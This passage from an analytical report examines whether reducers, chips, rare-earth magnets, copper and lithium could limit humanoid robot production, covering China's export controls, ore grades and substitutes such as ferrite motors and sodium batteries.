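These rates are lower than the 10–30 million estimated from historical production surges. The parts-based range deserves more weight because it accounts for the year or so that makers would lose before new plants opened. It is still somewhat optimistic, because its reducer figures multiply the 500,000 ceiling by 10 to 30 and so keep the assumption that humanoids get every reducer. That assumption matters less as output grows, since today's other buyers would need only a tenth of the supply if it grew tenfold.

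The production rate at the end of 2030 would also be much higher than the average over the preceding years. If production climbed steadily from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, the fleet would be about 2–3 million robots in the first case and 5–8 million in the second. It would be smaller if most of the growth in production came late, for example because 2028 was spent on construction.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* uses Epoch AI's upper estimates, 5–15 million humanoids a year, to check early robot growth in Binder's model. The model passes 20 million robots in the United States around year 4, which Binder calls broadly comparable after allowing for the time to build the first robot factories. The match gives some support for the model's order of magnitude, but the model leaves out reducers and covers only one country, while Epoch AI's parts estimate is global.

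Other robots are easier to mass-produce than humanoids. A quadruped needs fewer reducers, so current reducer output would be enough for 750,000 quadrupeds a year, and Denain and Rivière give a central estimate of 8–15 million a year for the end of 2030. Drones need no precision reducers, and production can start before any large factory is built. Denain and Rivière expect 100–200 million drones a year without serious shortages, but 1 billion would require far more propellers than the world can make now. If useful work doesn't need a human shape, the robot fleet could grow well beyond the humanoid figures.

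### Would robots run out of chips?

Each robot also needs computing hardware to control it. Humanoid makers mostly use off-the-shelf AI modules such as Nvidia's Jetson, and McKinsey sees no scarcity of these. Combining them with joint controllers and safety systems is difficult because no standard, safety-certified computer for humanoids exists yet.

A robot with human-level skills might need much more computing, which Binder assumes data centres would supply. At Binder's central estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain, a robot working around the clock would need about a quarter of an AI chip, so ten million robots would need 2.7 million chips. At Binder's prices, the computing would cost about $14,000 per robot, including its share of the data centre, which is roughly half the price of a $30,000 body.

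That estimate is extremely uncertain. If matching a brain took 100 times as much computing as estimated, which is near the top of the range Binder cites, each robot would need 27 chips, costing $1.4 million in total, and chips would run short long before reducers did. If it took a hundredth of the estimate, one chip could control several hundred robots.

A reader suggested to Binder that chips were a possible bottleneck because such a complex industry might be hard to double every year, however much money went into it, though the shortage might only appear after the fourth doubling. Binder replied that a larger chip industry could make up for long lead times. That would require a lot of building in advance. If a chip plant takes three years to build and output has to double every year, the plants under construction at any moment must have seven times the total capacity of existing plants.

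The reply works better for an economy that has been growing fast for years than for the first few years after a demand shock, when those extra plants would not yet exist. The wider chip industry is also growing slowly. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* puts the market's growth at only 11% a year in constant dollars, which would double it in six to seven years, and attributes most of the recent rise in sales to higher prices. AI chips are only part of that market, so their output can grow faster if makers switch capacity from other products, but robot owners would have to bid for them against every other user of AI. Production of older types of chip should be easier to expand, as another of Binder's readers suggested, because it doesn't depend on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits.

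## Would rare-earth magnets limit the number of robots?

Most robot motors use neodymium-iron-boron (NdFeB) magnets, the strongest permanent magnets on the market, and China makes nearly all of these magnets. Robots with fewer precision reducers need bigger magnets.

### Why robot joints use these magnets

In an electric motor, a magnet's field pushes against the current in copper coils. A stronger magnet gives more torque from the same current in a motor of the same size. This matters a lot in a robot, which has to fit each motor inside a limb and carry its weight. Ferrite magnets, the cheap ceramic kind found in loudspeakers, are about a tenth as strong as rare-earth magnets, according to *Rare Earth Elements*, an April 2026 report by the International Energy Agency.

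Four of the 17 rare-earth elements go into NdFeB magnets. The light ones, neodymium and praseodymium (together called NdPr), make up over a quarter of the weight of most of these magnets and give them their strength. The heavy ones, dysprosium and terbium, keep a hot magnet from losing its magnetisation. They replace some of the NdPr, so a more heat-resistant magnet is somewhat weaker.

One kilogram of terbium replaces 2.5 kg of dysprosium but costs over four times as much per kilogram, so motor makers reserve it for motors that need both strength and heat resistance. Alden counts each kilogram of terbium as 2.5 kg of dysprosium, and the supply figures for heavy rare earths below use the same conversion.

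### How much goes into one humanoid

Published estimates range from 2 to 4.5 kg of magnet per robot. Robots with high gear ratios are near the bottom of the range, and those with quasi-direct drives are near the top.

Robot makers don't disclose which grade of magnet they use, so Alden inferred it from the specifications of a motor sold for robot joints. The motor's coils can reach 155°C, and the magnets stay cooler than the coils. That suggests grades H, which withstands 120°C, and SH, which withstands 150°C. Both are in the middle of a scale of seven grades.

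A US Department of Energy table gives 28 g of dysprosium and 272 g of NdPr per kilogram of H-grade magnet, and 42 g and 258 g for SH. Alden halves the dysprosium because many manufacturers no longer mix it through the whole magnet. They coat the surface and let the dysprosium spread along the boundaries between the crystal grains, a technique called grain boundary diffusion. NdPr makes up the missing weight. With equal amounts of the two grades, a kilogram of magnet contains:

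heavy: (14 + 21)/2 = 17.5 g

light: (286 + 279)/2 = 282.5 g

A robot with 2–4.5 kg of magnets contains 35–79 g of heavy rare earths and 0.57–1.3 kg of light ones. At the midpoint, 3.25 kg of magnets contain 57 g of heavy and 0.92 kg of light rare earths, or about 1 kg in total.

That kilogram costs roughly $70, based on the IEA's estimate that the market for the four metals is worth about $6.4 billion a year. Even if the price rose tenfold, the metal would add only about 2% to the cost of a $30,000 robot. High prices alone would therefore not deter robot makers, who could outbid many other users.

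### From ten million robots a year to a billion

In 2024, suppliers worldwide sold about 87,000 tonnes of NdPr and the equivalent of 4,700 tonnes of dysprosium. The table compares these amounts with what humanoids would need. The ranges in brackets cover 2–4.5 kg of magnet per robot and, for the heavy metals, a magnet grade one step lower or higher than Alden assumed.

| Humanoids made per year | Share of 2024 heavy supply | Share of 2024 light supply |
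|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 12% (4–25%) | 11% (6–15%) |
| 100 million | 120% (37–250%) | 106% (65–146%) |
| 1 billion | 12 times (4–25 times) | 11 times (6–15 times) |

The roughly 50,000 humanoids that makers will ship in 2026 need less than 0.1% of either supply. Making ten million a year would add 10,000 tonnes to annual demand for the four metals, which would be noticeable but manageable. Even without a robot boom, the IEA expects that demand to rise by a third, or about 30,000 tonnes, between 2024 and 2030.

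Building 100 million robots a year would take more than today's entire supply of the rare-earth metals used in magnets. If car makers and other buyers kept buying as much as they do now, total supply would have to slightly more than double. Demand for these metals has doubled since 2015 and supply has kept up, so a second doubling within ten years looks achievable. Doubling in two or three years would be much harder. If humanoid production reached 5–10 million a year at the end of 2030, which Denain and Rivière consider plausible after a demand shock, and then doubled every year, it would pass 100 million in 2034 or 2035. The rare-earth industry would therefore have about eight years to expand supply.

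Making a billion robots a year would require 12 or 13 times today's rare-earth supply, including the amount needed for existing uses. If supply kept growing at the pace of the past decade, it would take more than 30 years to reach that level. Todd's forecast of a billion robots a year within five years could therefore come true only if the robots used far less rare earth than today's designs.

*Humanoid robots and the future of motors and NdFeB markets*, by the consultancy Adamas Intelligence, estimates that 10 billion humanoids would use 186 times the world's yearly output of NdFeB magnets. At that rate, a billion robots would use almost 19 years' output. Alden's figures imply a lower number, about 11 years' supply of NdPr, but the two agree fairly well for such rough estimates.

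There is enough rare-earth ore in the ground for a very large fleet. A billion robots would contain about 1 million tonnes of the four metals. Known reserves of all rare earths exceed 90 million tonnes of oxide, though the magnet metals are only part of that.

Recycling old robots would help little while the fleet was growing fast. If robots last three years and production doubles every year, only an eighth as many robots wear out each year as are built, so their magnets could supply at most an eighth of the rare-earth metal for new ones. Once the fleet stopped growing, recycling could supply most of that metal.

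### Electric cars and the choice of grade

Car makers already buy these magnets on the scale that a large robot industry would need. Alden estimates that the average electric car sold in 2025 contained 1.4 kg of NdFeB magnet, less than half as much as a humanoid. But car motors run hotter, so their magnets need about 2.8 times as much heavy rare earth per kilogram, and one car uses as much heavy rare earth as 1.2 humanoids. The 21 million electric cars sold in 2025 used about 31% of the world's heavy rare earth supply, enough for 26 million humanoids. Each car needs less of the light rare earths (NdPr) than a humanoid does, so 10 million humanoids would use more NdPr than a full year of electric car production.

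The IEA gives higher figures for cars, with 2–4 kg of magnet per motor and 8.5–11% heavy elements by weight, but these can't be typical of the whole market. Even at the bottom of both ranges, the roughly 19 million magnet motors in cars sold in 2025 would have used about 3,300 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium, nearly all of the 3,500 tonnes sold in 2024. The IEA also estimates that electric cars account for 9% of demand for the four metals, which fits Alden's figures much better.

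Ten million humanoid robots would take 12% of the supply of heavy rare earths and 11% of the supply of light ones, so demand for both would rise at about the same rate. Alden argues that a humanoid boom would shift demand from heavy elements towards light ones, which Western firms already produce. That is true compared with electric cars, but not compared with the market as a whole.

The estimate for heavy rare earths is also the less certain of the two. Alden calculates that using magnets one grade higher or lower on average would change heavy rare-earth use by up to 50%. If robots ran cool enough for the next grade down, making 10 million a year might take only 6% of the heavy supply instead of 12%. The amount of light metal (NdPr) barely changes with grade, differing by less than 3% between H and SH. So even if engineers eliminated dysprosium entirely, today's light-metal supply would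 be enough for only about 95 million robots a year.

### Ore, refining and magnet-making

Making rare-earth magnets involves several industries. Miners dig up the ore and concentrate it. Refiners separate the elements, which can take hundreds of stages because they are chemically so similar. Other plants turn the separated oxides into metal and alloy powder, which magnet makers press, bake and cut. China's share of production rises from mining to magnet making.

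| Stage | China's share in 2024 | Expected output outside China in 2035 (tonnes of magnet metals) | Humanoids per year this could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 60% | over 50,000 | about 50 million |
| Refining | 91% | under 40,000 | under 40 million |
| Magnets | 94% | 18,000 | about 18 million |

The third column includes existing plants and announced projects, some of which will probably fail. In a July 2026 report, the IEA estimated that planned refining outside China would equal about two-thirds of the supply expected to be mined outside China, and planned magnet production only one-third. Unless companies plan more plants, most of the metal mined outside China in 2035 would have to go to China to be made into magnets.

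The last column assumes that robot makers get the entire supply. But the IEA expects other buyers outside China to need about 60,000 tonnes of magnet metals a year by 2035, more than three times what magnet plants outside China would use. Supply outside China is even tighter today. Refiners there produce about 7,800 tonnes of NdPr a year, enough for 8.5 million humanoids, and magnet makers there use about 5,600 tonnes of rare earths, enough for fewer than 6 million.

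Magnet-making lags behind mining mainly because few firms outside China make the equipment or know the process well. The IEA reports that suppliers outside China charge 5 to 12 times as much for machines that make rare-earth metals, alloys and magnets, and often take two to three times as long to deliver them. Much of the skill, such as how to run a furnace so that the magnets meet specifications, comes from experience.

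Money would be a smaller problem. The IEA estimates that meeting all projected demand outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years. Selling ten million robots in a year at $30,000 each would bring in $300 billion. A robot industry that size could afford the plants, but it would still have to wait for the machinery and train the staff.

### Why more dysprosium means more of everything else

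Rare earths occur together in the same ore, so a miner can't dig up only one of them. For every kilogram of dysprosium sold in 2024, the industry sold about 70 kg of other rare earths. Nearly half of that was cerium and lanthanum, which sell for very little and go into products such as catalysts and glass polish. The four magnet metals make up half of the market by weight but 96% by value.

Doubling the output of every mine to supply 100 million robots a year would therefore also produce about 100,000 tonnes more cerium and lanthanum. There would be few buyers for the extra, so sales of the magnet metals would have to cover almost the whole cost of mining and processing. A rise in the price of dysprosium alone also does little to increase supply, because dysprosium is such a small part of what a typical mine sells. The industry calls this the basket problem.

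Hard-rock mines such as Mountain Pass in California contain mostly light rare earths. Clays in southern China, Myanmar and a few other countries contain a much higher proportion of the heavy magnet metals dysprosium and terbium. Miners there typically extract the metals by injecting a salt solution into the ground, which can contaminate soil and groundwater. China and Myanmar together mine about 83% of the world's heavy magnet metals. Myanmar alone supplied over 40% in 2024, mostly from informal mines in a region where border closures interrupted trade at the end of that year.

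Heavy elements are also harder to separate, and can take up to 40 times as many stages as light ones. But as Alden points out, deposits rich in heavy elements also contain plenty of light ones, while the reverse isn't true. Brazil's Serra Verde mine, the only significant source of heavy rare earths outside Asia, produces all four magnet metals. New mines like it would ease both shortages, though they take years to open.

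If a demand shock made robots extremely valuable, the basket problem would probably raise costs more than it limited output. Each robot contains only about $70 of metal, so makers could afford to pay mines to store the unwanted cerium. But the extra separation plants would still have to be built.

### China's export controls

China currently has two sets of controls on rare-earth exports, and only one is in effect.

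On 4 April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven elements, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. The rule doesn't cover refined neodymium or praseodymium. Officials decide each application separately. The rule was still in force on 1 December 2026, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

On 9 October 2025, China announced much wider rules that covered five more elements and more processing equipment. They would also have required licences for goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths or Chinese technology. A motor built in Germany around a Chinese magnet could have needed Beijing's approval before its maker sold it to an American robot company. China suspended these rules for a year in November 2025, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China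 extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The American and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen ten days later but reached no new agreement on rare earths, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). A separate suspension, for certain other minerals bound for the United States, lasts until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

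The April 2025 controls showed how quickly a shortage can reach factories. China's magnet exports fell sharply in April and May, and some car makers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere cut production or temporarily closed plants. Musk told investors in April that the controls had also affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot and that the company was seeking a licence. Exports recovered over the following months as officials granted licences, but prices outside China stayed high. In its July report, the IEA put European prices for dysprosium and terbium at about five times those in China.

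These controls affect where companies can build robots more than how many the world can build. Chinese firms already make most humanoids and can buy magnets at home. Companies elsewhere depend heavily on China, which exported 57,000 tonnes of magnets in 2025, enough for about 17 million humanoids. If China stopped granting licences during a robot boom, production elsewhere could grow only as fast as new mines, refineries and magnet plants could be built outside China.

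### Could robots use fewer rare earths?

Reducing the dysprosium in each magnet is the least disruptive change, because the robot's design stays much the same. Alden's estimate already assumes that grain boundary diffusion has halved the amount used, and without that reduction 10 million robots would need 24% of the heavy rare-earth supply. Magnet makers outside China may struggle to achieve this, because the technique is heavily patented and falls under China's controls on technology exports. The IEA knows of only one equipment supplier outside China, and its machines cost about 12 times as much. Better cooling would also help, since a cooler motor can use a lower grade of magnet.

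Replacing one heavy rare earth with another has been less dependable. After April 2025, magnet makers began using holmium in place of dysprosium and terbium because it was not under export controls. China added holmium to its control list that October.

None of these measures saves any light rare-earth metal. Saving it requires a different motor or gearbox. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths, but Alden estimates that a ferrite motor has to be about 30% heavier to deliver the same torque, and it is usually bulkier. That would be acceptable in most joints but not in the fingers, where space is tight. Hands contain only a modest share of a robot's magnets, so makers could keep NdFeB there and still save most of the metal. The true weight increase may be larger than 30%, though, because heavier arms and legs take more torque and battery power to move.

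Motors without permanent magnets use electric current to create their entire magnetic field. Robots often have to hold a joint still under load, and such a motor would draw extra current the whole time, draining the battery and heating the joint. These motors suit cars much better because a car's motor rarely has to hold a fixed position. Switching all electric cars to them would free enough heavy rare-earth metal for 26 million humanoids a year, but Adamas Intelligence warns that these motors would increase demand for copper.

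Raising gear ratios enough to cut magnet mass from 4.5 kg to 2 kg, the top and bottom of the range, would save more than half of the rare earths. But it would require more precision reducers, which are likely to run short sooner than magnets.

A new material, iron nitride, could avoid these compromises. Iron nitride magnets contain no rare earths and could in theory be nearly as strong as NdFeB magnets. The American company Niron Magnetics has begun building a factory for them in Minnesota. But they don't yet tolerate heat well, and nobody has made them on a large scale.

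Japan's experience suggests that industry can adapt when rare earths become scarce. After China restricted exports in 2010 and prices rose as much as tenfold, the Japanese government paid for programmes to redesign motors, and the country's rare-earth demand is now nearly 30% below its 2010 level. The IEA attributes the fall to the redesigns, but some of it may reflect magnet production moving abroad. Japan's share of the world's high-performance magnet production fell from nearly half in 2005 to about 5% in 2024.

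Combining the options could save much more. Suppose engineers used high gear ratios to cut the magnets in each robot to 2 kg, then used ferrite motors in the joints that held two-thirds of that mass. Each robot would need about 0.19 kg of NdPr, a fifth of Alden's middle estimate. A hundred million robots a year would then take about 22% of today's light supply, and a billion would take a little over twice that supply instead of 11 times. The robots would be heavier and need more gearboxes, but magnet supply would no longer rule out building a billion a year.

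## Is there enough copper and lithium?

Robots need copper for motor windings and wiring, and lithium for batteries. A billion humanoids with 6.5 kg of copper each would contain 6.5 million tonnes. That is less than 1% of the world's copper reserves but more than a quarter of what mines produce in a year. Whether there is enough therefore depends on whether the limit is the metal in the ground, the rate of mining or the cost of producing another tonne. A growing fleet would also need power lines, factories and vehicles, which would probably take far more copper than the robots themselves.

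### Metal in the ground

Reserves are deposits that companies could mine profitably today. Resources also include deposits that are too poor or too little explored to mine yet. The US Geological Survey (USGS) report *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) puts copper reserves at 980 million tonnes and 2025 mine output at 23 million. As of 2015, copper resources included 1.5 billion tonnes in known deposits and probably another 3.5 billion in undiscovered ones. *Lithium* (Jaskula, 2026) puts lithium reserves at 37 million tonnes and 2025 mine output outside the United States at about 290,000 tonnes.

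At these rates, copper reserves would last 43 years and lithium reserves 128 years, but the world won't run out on those dates, because companies keep adding to reserves. USGS's estimate of lithium reserves rose from 30 million to 37 million tonnes in one year, an increase equal to 24 times that year's mine output. For copper, S&P Global's *Copper Discoveries Lag as Industry Focuses on Expansion Over Addition* (2026) reports no major discovery in 2025, but its estimate of the copper in major deposits found since 1990 still grew by 37 million tonnes in a year, mostly because companies found more metal at existing sites. Of those 263 major deposits, 165 have yet to enter production.

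### How much does a humanoid contain?

The most widely quoted figures, from the bank Morgan Stanley, are 6.5 kg of copper and 2 kg of lithium per robot (Anand 2025, *Humanoids' Insatiable Hunger for Minerals*). S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) gives 4–8 kg of copper. Of this, 2–3.5 kg is in the motors and other actuators, 1–2 kg is in the wiring, and the rest is in the battery, sensors and chips. The consultancy CRU also gives 4–8 kg in *The next commodity battleground humanoid robots*.

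Morgan Stanley's figure of 2 kg of lithium per humanoid almost certainly refers to lithium carbonate, which the industry often uses to measure lithium but which is only 19% lithium by weight. Batteries used about 230,000 tonnes of lithium in 2025, based on Jaskula's figures, and the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) puts battery demand that year at just over 1.5 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), or about 0.15 kg of lithium per kWh. At that rate, 2 kg of pure lithium would be enough for a 13 kWh battery, several times larger than a humanoid needs, while 2 kg of carbonate would be enough for 2.4 kWh. Comparing Morgan Stanley's figure directly with mine output, which is measured by lithium content, would exaggerate the demand fivefold.

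Adamas Intelligence's estimate supports this reading. The firm said in an S&P Global article that 10 billion humanoids would need more than ten times the world's yearly lithium output, which implies roughly 0.3 kg per robot.

The table assumes 6.5 kg of copper and a 2 kWh battery containing 0.31 kg of lithium.

| Humanoids made per year | Copper (share of 2025 mine output) | Lithium (share of 2025 mine output) | Batteries (share of 2025 demand) |
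|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 65,000 tonnes (0.3%) | 3,100 tonnes (1%) | 0.02 TWh (1%) |
| 100 million | 650,000 tonnes (3%) | 31,000 tonnes (11%) | 0.2 TWh (13%) |
| 1 billion | 6.5 million tonnes (28%) | 310,000 tonnes (106%) | 2 TWh (133%) |

Battery demand grew by over 35% in 2025. If it grew as fast in 2026, 2 TWh would be about one year's supply. With the 3 kWh batteries that Denain and Rivière assumed, robots would need 50% more lithium.

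Morgan Stanley expects a fleet of a billion robots by 2050, and building them would take many years. S&P Global modelled a fleet that reaches a billion by 2040. Factories would make 205 million robots in that year, each containing 8 kg of copper. That adds up to 1.6 million tonnes, or 6% of today's total copper demand. InvestMETS's *Robots join critical minerals queue* reports a similar Morgan Stanley estimate that humanoids could add demand equal to about 5% of the copper and 20% of the lithium the world will use in 2030.

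These estimates may leave out replacement batteries. Binder assumes that a working robot draws about 1 kW, which would drain a 2 kWh battery in two hours. A robot working around the clock would need about 4,400 full charges a year, and lithium-ion batteries typically last a few thousand charges. A billion such robots might therefore need close to a billion new batteries a year, even after the fleet stopped growing. Robots that stay in one place could draw power from a cable instead.

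### Copper outside the robots

The world's buildings, power networks, vehicles and machines contain over 450 million tonnes of copper, according to S&P Global. That is about 55 kg per person, eight times as much as a humanoid robot contains.

As a rough guide, suppose each robot added to the fleet needs another 55 kg of copper in power lines, factories and data centres. Adding 100 million robots in a year would then take 5.5 million tonnes, or 24% of annual mine output. The robots themselves would take another 3%. Adding a billion would take 55 million tonnes for the equipment, more than two years' output. The figure could be lower, since robots don't need homes or air conditioning, or higher, since they would work in places full of electrical equipment. This equipment lasts much longer than a robot, so a replacement robot would need little new copper beyond its own.

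AI has followed the same pattern. *Mineral demand from AI data centers* (Amoah, Brown and colleagues, 2026) modelled 20 materials and found that most of the demand for critical materials comes from bulk infrastructure. S&P Global expects data centres to use 2.5 million tonnes of copper a year by 2040, up from 1.1 million in 2025. About 0.7 million tonnes of that increase comes after 2035, when S&P Global assumes that robotics will set off a second wave of construction. This is as much copper as 100 million humanoids contain. The size of the wave is a guess modelled on the boom that followed ChatGPT.

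Most of the lithium could also go into equipment outside the robots. If a billion robots drawing 1 kW each ran on solar power, they would need 12 TWh of storage to work through 12 hours of darkness. That is six times the capacity of their own batteries. Using lithium batteries for all of it would take more than six years of today's lithium output.

### What a projected supply gap means

In its 2026 outlook, the IEA projects that copper supply will fall about 25% short of demand in 2035. A year earlier, it had projected a gap of 30%. The projected gap narrowed mainly because of new projects in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Zambia. The IEA also expects lithium supply to fall short of demand through 2035, though that gap has narrowed too. Anand expected a much larger lithium deficit, close to 80% by 2040.

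Forecasters get these figures by comparing projected demand with the output they expect from existing mines and announced projects, so none of them is a forecast that the metal will physically run out. S&P Global, for example, counts 90–100% of the planned output of committed projects, 65% for probable ones and 40% for possible ones. On that basis, it expects mine output to fall from 23 million to 22 million tonnes by 2040, while recycling rises from 4 million to 10 million. Projected demand is 42 million tonnes, which leaves a gap of 10 million.

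Much of such a gap exists because companies haven't yet planned the mines that could fill it. Buyers can't use more copper than is available, so prices would rise until some of them used less and miners and scrap dealers supplied more. The gap measures how much the market would have to adjust, which could still be painful.

Demand is just as uncertain. The IEA expects copper use to grow by about 7 million tonnes by 2040, to roughly 35 million, while S&P Global expects it to grow by 14 million. The difference is more than the copper a billion humanoids would contain. Mining companies, including BHP and Rio Tinto, supported S&P Global's study and could benefit if governments worried about a shortage, though S&P Global says the conclusions are its own.

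The growth in copper demand that the IEA projects comes mainly from power grids, electric cars and data centres, so a robot boom would add to an already tight market. Building 100 million robots a year, along with equipment containing 55 kg of copper for each robot, would take about 6 million tonnes of copper a year. That would nearly double the growth the IEA expects by 2040.

### Prices and investment in 2026

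Copper passed $12,000 a tonne for the first time in December 2025 and $14,000 in May 2026, according to *Acid test*, an article on the trade site Mining.com. The price was about $13,500 in July. Some causes of the rise were temporary. In 2025, disruptions such as a mudflow at Indonesia's Grasberg mine and flooding at Kamoa-Kakula in the Congo cut output by 1.5 million tonnes, enough copper for 230 million humanoids. Then the closure of the Strait of Hormuz and a Chinese export ban caused a shortage of sulphuric acid, which miners use to produce over 15% of the world's newly mined copper.

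At $13,500 a tonne, the copper in a humanoid costs $88. Even if the price of copper tripled, a $30,000 robot would cost only 0.6% more. The equipment around the robots is more sensitive to material prices. Materials such as copper make up 10–15% of the price of transformers and power cables, according to the IEA, so if those materials tripled in price, the equipment would cost 20–30% more.

Companies focused on copper invested 8% more in 2025, while lithium companies cut investment by about 40% after a period of low prices. Lithium prices more than doubled between January 2025 and April 2026. Investment cuts like these can cause a shortage several years later, when the cancelled mines would have opened.

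Still, lithium supply has recently grown much faster than copper supply. Copper mine output has risen by only about 7 million tonnes since 2010. Lithium mines raised output by 31% in 2025, and the extra 68,000 tonnes would be enough for 220 million humanoids. The USGS expects world lithium production capacity to double in five years. But lithium demand has been growing by about 25% a year, fast enough to double in just over three years, so other buyers could easily absorb the increase.

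The IEA estimates that copper mining and refining need about $310 billion of investment through 2040. A large robot industry could afford this, as it could afford magnet plants, but spending more does less to shorten the time it takes to open a mine.

### How poorer ore makes mining harder

Miners usually dig the best ore first. South American copper mines got about 1.3 tonnes of copper from every 100 tonnes of ore in 2000, and 0.7 tonnes in 2024. As the ore gets poorer, miners must dig, crush and process more rock for each tonne of metal. Smelting is unaffected, because mines first concentrate the ore to a standard strength of about 30% copper.

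In an appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes that the capital needed to mine a tonne of metal is inversely proportional to ore grade, so halving the grade doubles the capital. The table shows Binder's estimates of the copper grade miners would reach as the world economy and its capital stock grew. The third column is calculated from the grade and ignores copper lost in processing.

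| Size of economy | Copper grade | Ore per tonne of copper | Mining capital per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.5% | 200 tonnes | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 270 tonnes | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 400 tonnes | 2 times |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 670 tonnes | 3.3 times |

The smooth relationship probably stops holding before the last row. Conventional processing works down to a grade of about 0.2%. A much sharper limit, which the geologist Brian Skinner called the mineralogical barrier, lies at around 0.1%. Above it, copper forms separate mineral grains that a mill can sort from the rest of the crushed rock. Below it, most copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, so a plant would have to break down the rock chemically to free them, which would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

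Iron and aluminium have no such barrier, because they are common throughout the Earth's crust. Lithium is less common but still plentiful relative to demand. Binder estimates that mining a tonne of it in an economy ten times today's size would take only 1.3 times as much capital as it does now.

Evidence on how ore grade affects energy use is mixed. One study that Binder cites covered 34 metals and found that, when smelting is included, energy use rises more slowly than the inverse rule predicts. With its exponent of 0.6, halving the grade would raise energy use by only about 50%. Another found that energy use in mining and milling alone rises faster than the rule predicts, because poorer ore needs finer grinding.

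Falling ore grades are only one reason mines are getting more expensive. *Acid test* reports that the capital needed per tonne of new capacity at existing copper mines has risen 65% since 2020. That is more than Binder expects from doubling the economy. Average grades have fallen only 40% since 1991, and deeper deposits and general inflation probably explain part of the rise. Binder's multipliers for copper may therefore be too low.

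### Why Binder's model barely slows down

Binder estimates that poorer ores would reduce the growth rate at emergency utilisation from 0.79 to 0.77 a year. The economy would take about eight days longer to double.

The loss is small because mines are a small part of the capital that a fast-growing economy needs. If an industry holds a share s of all capital and suddenly needs m times as much per unit of output, total capital rises by a factor of 1 + s(m − 1), and growth falls by the same factor:

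new growth rate = 0.788 / (1 + s(m − 1))

Binder's model gives a growth rate of 0.751 when mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc need 20 times as much capital. Solving for s gives a share of about 0.26%, so even the 3.3-fold increase at the bottom of the table would reduce growth by only 0.005. Most of the 0.02 comes from other ores and from rounding up.

The 2017 tables behind the model probably understate how much copper a robot economy would need, because they describe an economy that ran mostly on fossil fuels. An electric car, for example, contains 2.9 times as much copper as a conventional one. But even if every industry needed twice as much copper, and mining it took 3.3 times as much capital, growth would fall by only about 0.01. The model also leaves out the extra fuel and power needed to process poorer ore. Including them would increase this small loss.

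Binder is too pessimistic about how much copper it would take to double the capital stock. The appendix assumes nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling would take another 800 million. S&P Global estimates that a little over half that much is in use. Much of the rest has ended up in landfills or abandoned equipment. Doubling might therefore take only about 450 million tonnes, and ore grades would fall more slowly than in the table.

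The more serious problem is that exponential growth would quickly use up the good ore. An economy that doubled every year would be ten times as large after 3.3 years. With today's mix of materials, it would need about 4 billion tonnes of new copper, most of the 5 billion that USGS estimates for known and undiscovered deposits combined. The next doubling would need another 4.5 billion. Binder's estimate of a small loss of growth is therefore believable for the first two or three doublings of the world's capital stock, but after that the economy would have to use much less copper per unit of capital.

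The calculation also assumes that mine output can double as often as everything else. Doubling the world's copper stock even once within ten years would take 45 million tonnes a year, about twice what mines produce now. Companies may not be able to open mines that quickly, even though the extra mining equipment costs little.

### Aluminium in place of copper

Aluminium conducts electricity about 61% as well as copper of the same thickness, but is only a third as dense. An aluminium cable therefore needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current, though it weighs half as much. Most overhead transmission lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large as those with copper windings.

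Binder concludes that this limits the cost of copper scarcity, since most electrical equipment could switch away from copper if it became expensive enough. S&P Global is less optimistic because many manufacturers have already replaced copper where it was easy. Copper is hard to replace in underground cables, where space is tight, and in dense AI data centres, which need it to carry away heat. They disagree partly because they have different copper prices in mind. S&P Global forecasts an ordinary market up to 2040, while Binder considers an economy several times larger, where copper could be scarce enough to justify bulkier equipment.

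Robots would probably be among the last products to switch from copper to aluminium, because their joints have little spare room and each robot's copper costs so little. Power companies could switch more easily. Replacing one tonne of copper in overhead cables would take half a tonne of aluminium and free enough copper for about 150 humanoids. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, is plentiful, but smelting a tonne of the metal takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity. A large-scale switch would therefore reduce some of the demand for mined copper but increase the demand for electricity.

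### Sodium in place of lithium

Sodium-ion batteries work much like lithium-ion ones but use sodium, which is plentiful in ordinary salt. They usually store less energy per kilogram, so a humanoid would have to carry a heavier battery or recharge more often. The extra weight hardly matters for a battery that sits beside a solar farm.

Sodium batteries may therefore be best used for power storage, which would leave more lithium for robots and cars. In the example of a billion robots running on solar power overnight, sodium batteries could provide the 12 TWh of storage, so only the 2 TWh of batteries inside the robots would need lithium. They could also save copper, because sodium cells can use aluminium foil where lithium-ion cells need copper foil. If factories can make enough sodium batteries, the limit on lithium is easier to overcome than the limit on copper.

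### Could recycling fill the gap?

Copper can be recycled repeatedly without losing quality, but most of it stays in buildings and cables for decades. Lithium recycling is less developed. As with magnets, old robots would supply little metal while the fleet was growing fast.

Copper already in use is a better source. Discarded products contained about 8.4 million tonnes of copper in 2025, and recyclers recovered only half of it. Recovering the other half would have added 4.2 million tonnes, enough for about 650 million humanoids. S&P Global expects the recovery rate to reach 66% by 2040. Complete recovery isn't realistic, but cheap robot labour could make it easier to collect old products and separate copper from other materials, which is much of the difficulty.

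## Why do new mines take so long, and can that be shortened?

On average, about 16 years pass between the discovery of an ore deposit and the mine's first output. Construction takes only two or three of those years. Drilling, studies, permits and raising money take up the rest, so robots that build mines quickly would remove only part of the delay.

### From discovery to first output

Geologists look for places where the rock's chemistry, magnetism or density suggests ore, and drill there. S&P Global dates a copper discovery to the first drilling that finds metal a company might profitably mine. The company then drills many more holes to learn the deposit's size, shape and richness. In feasibility studies, engineers work out how to dig and process the ore, where to put the waste and whether the mine would make money.

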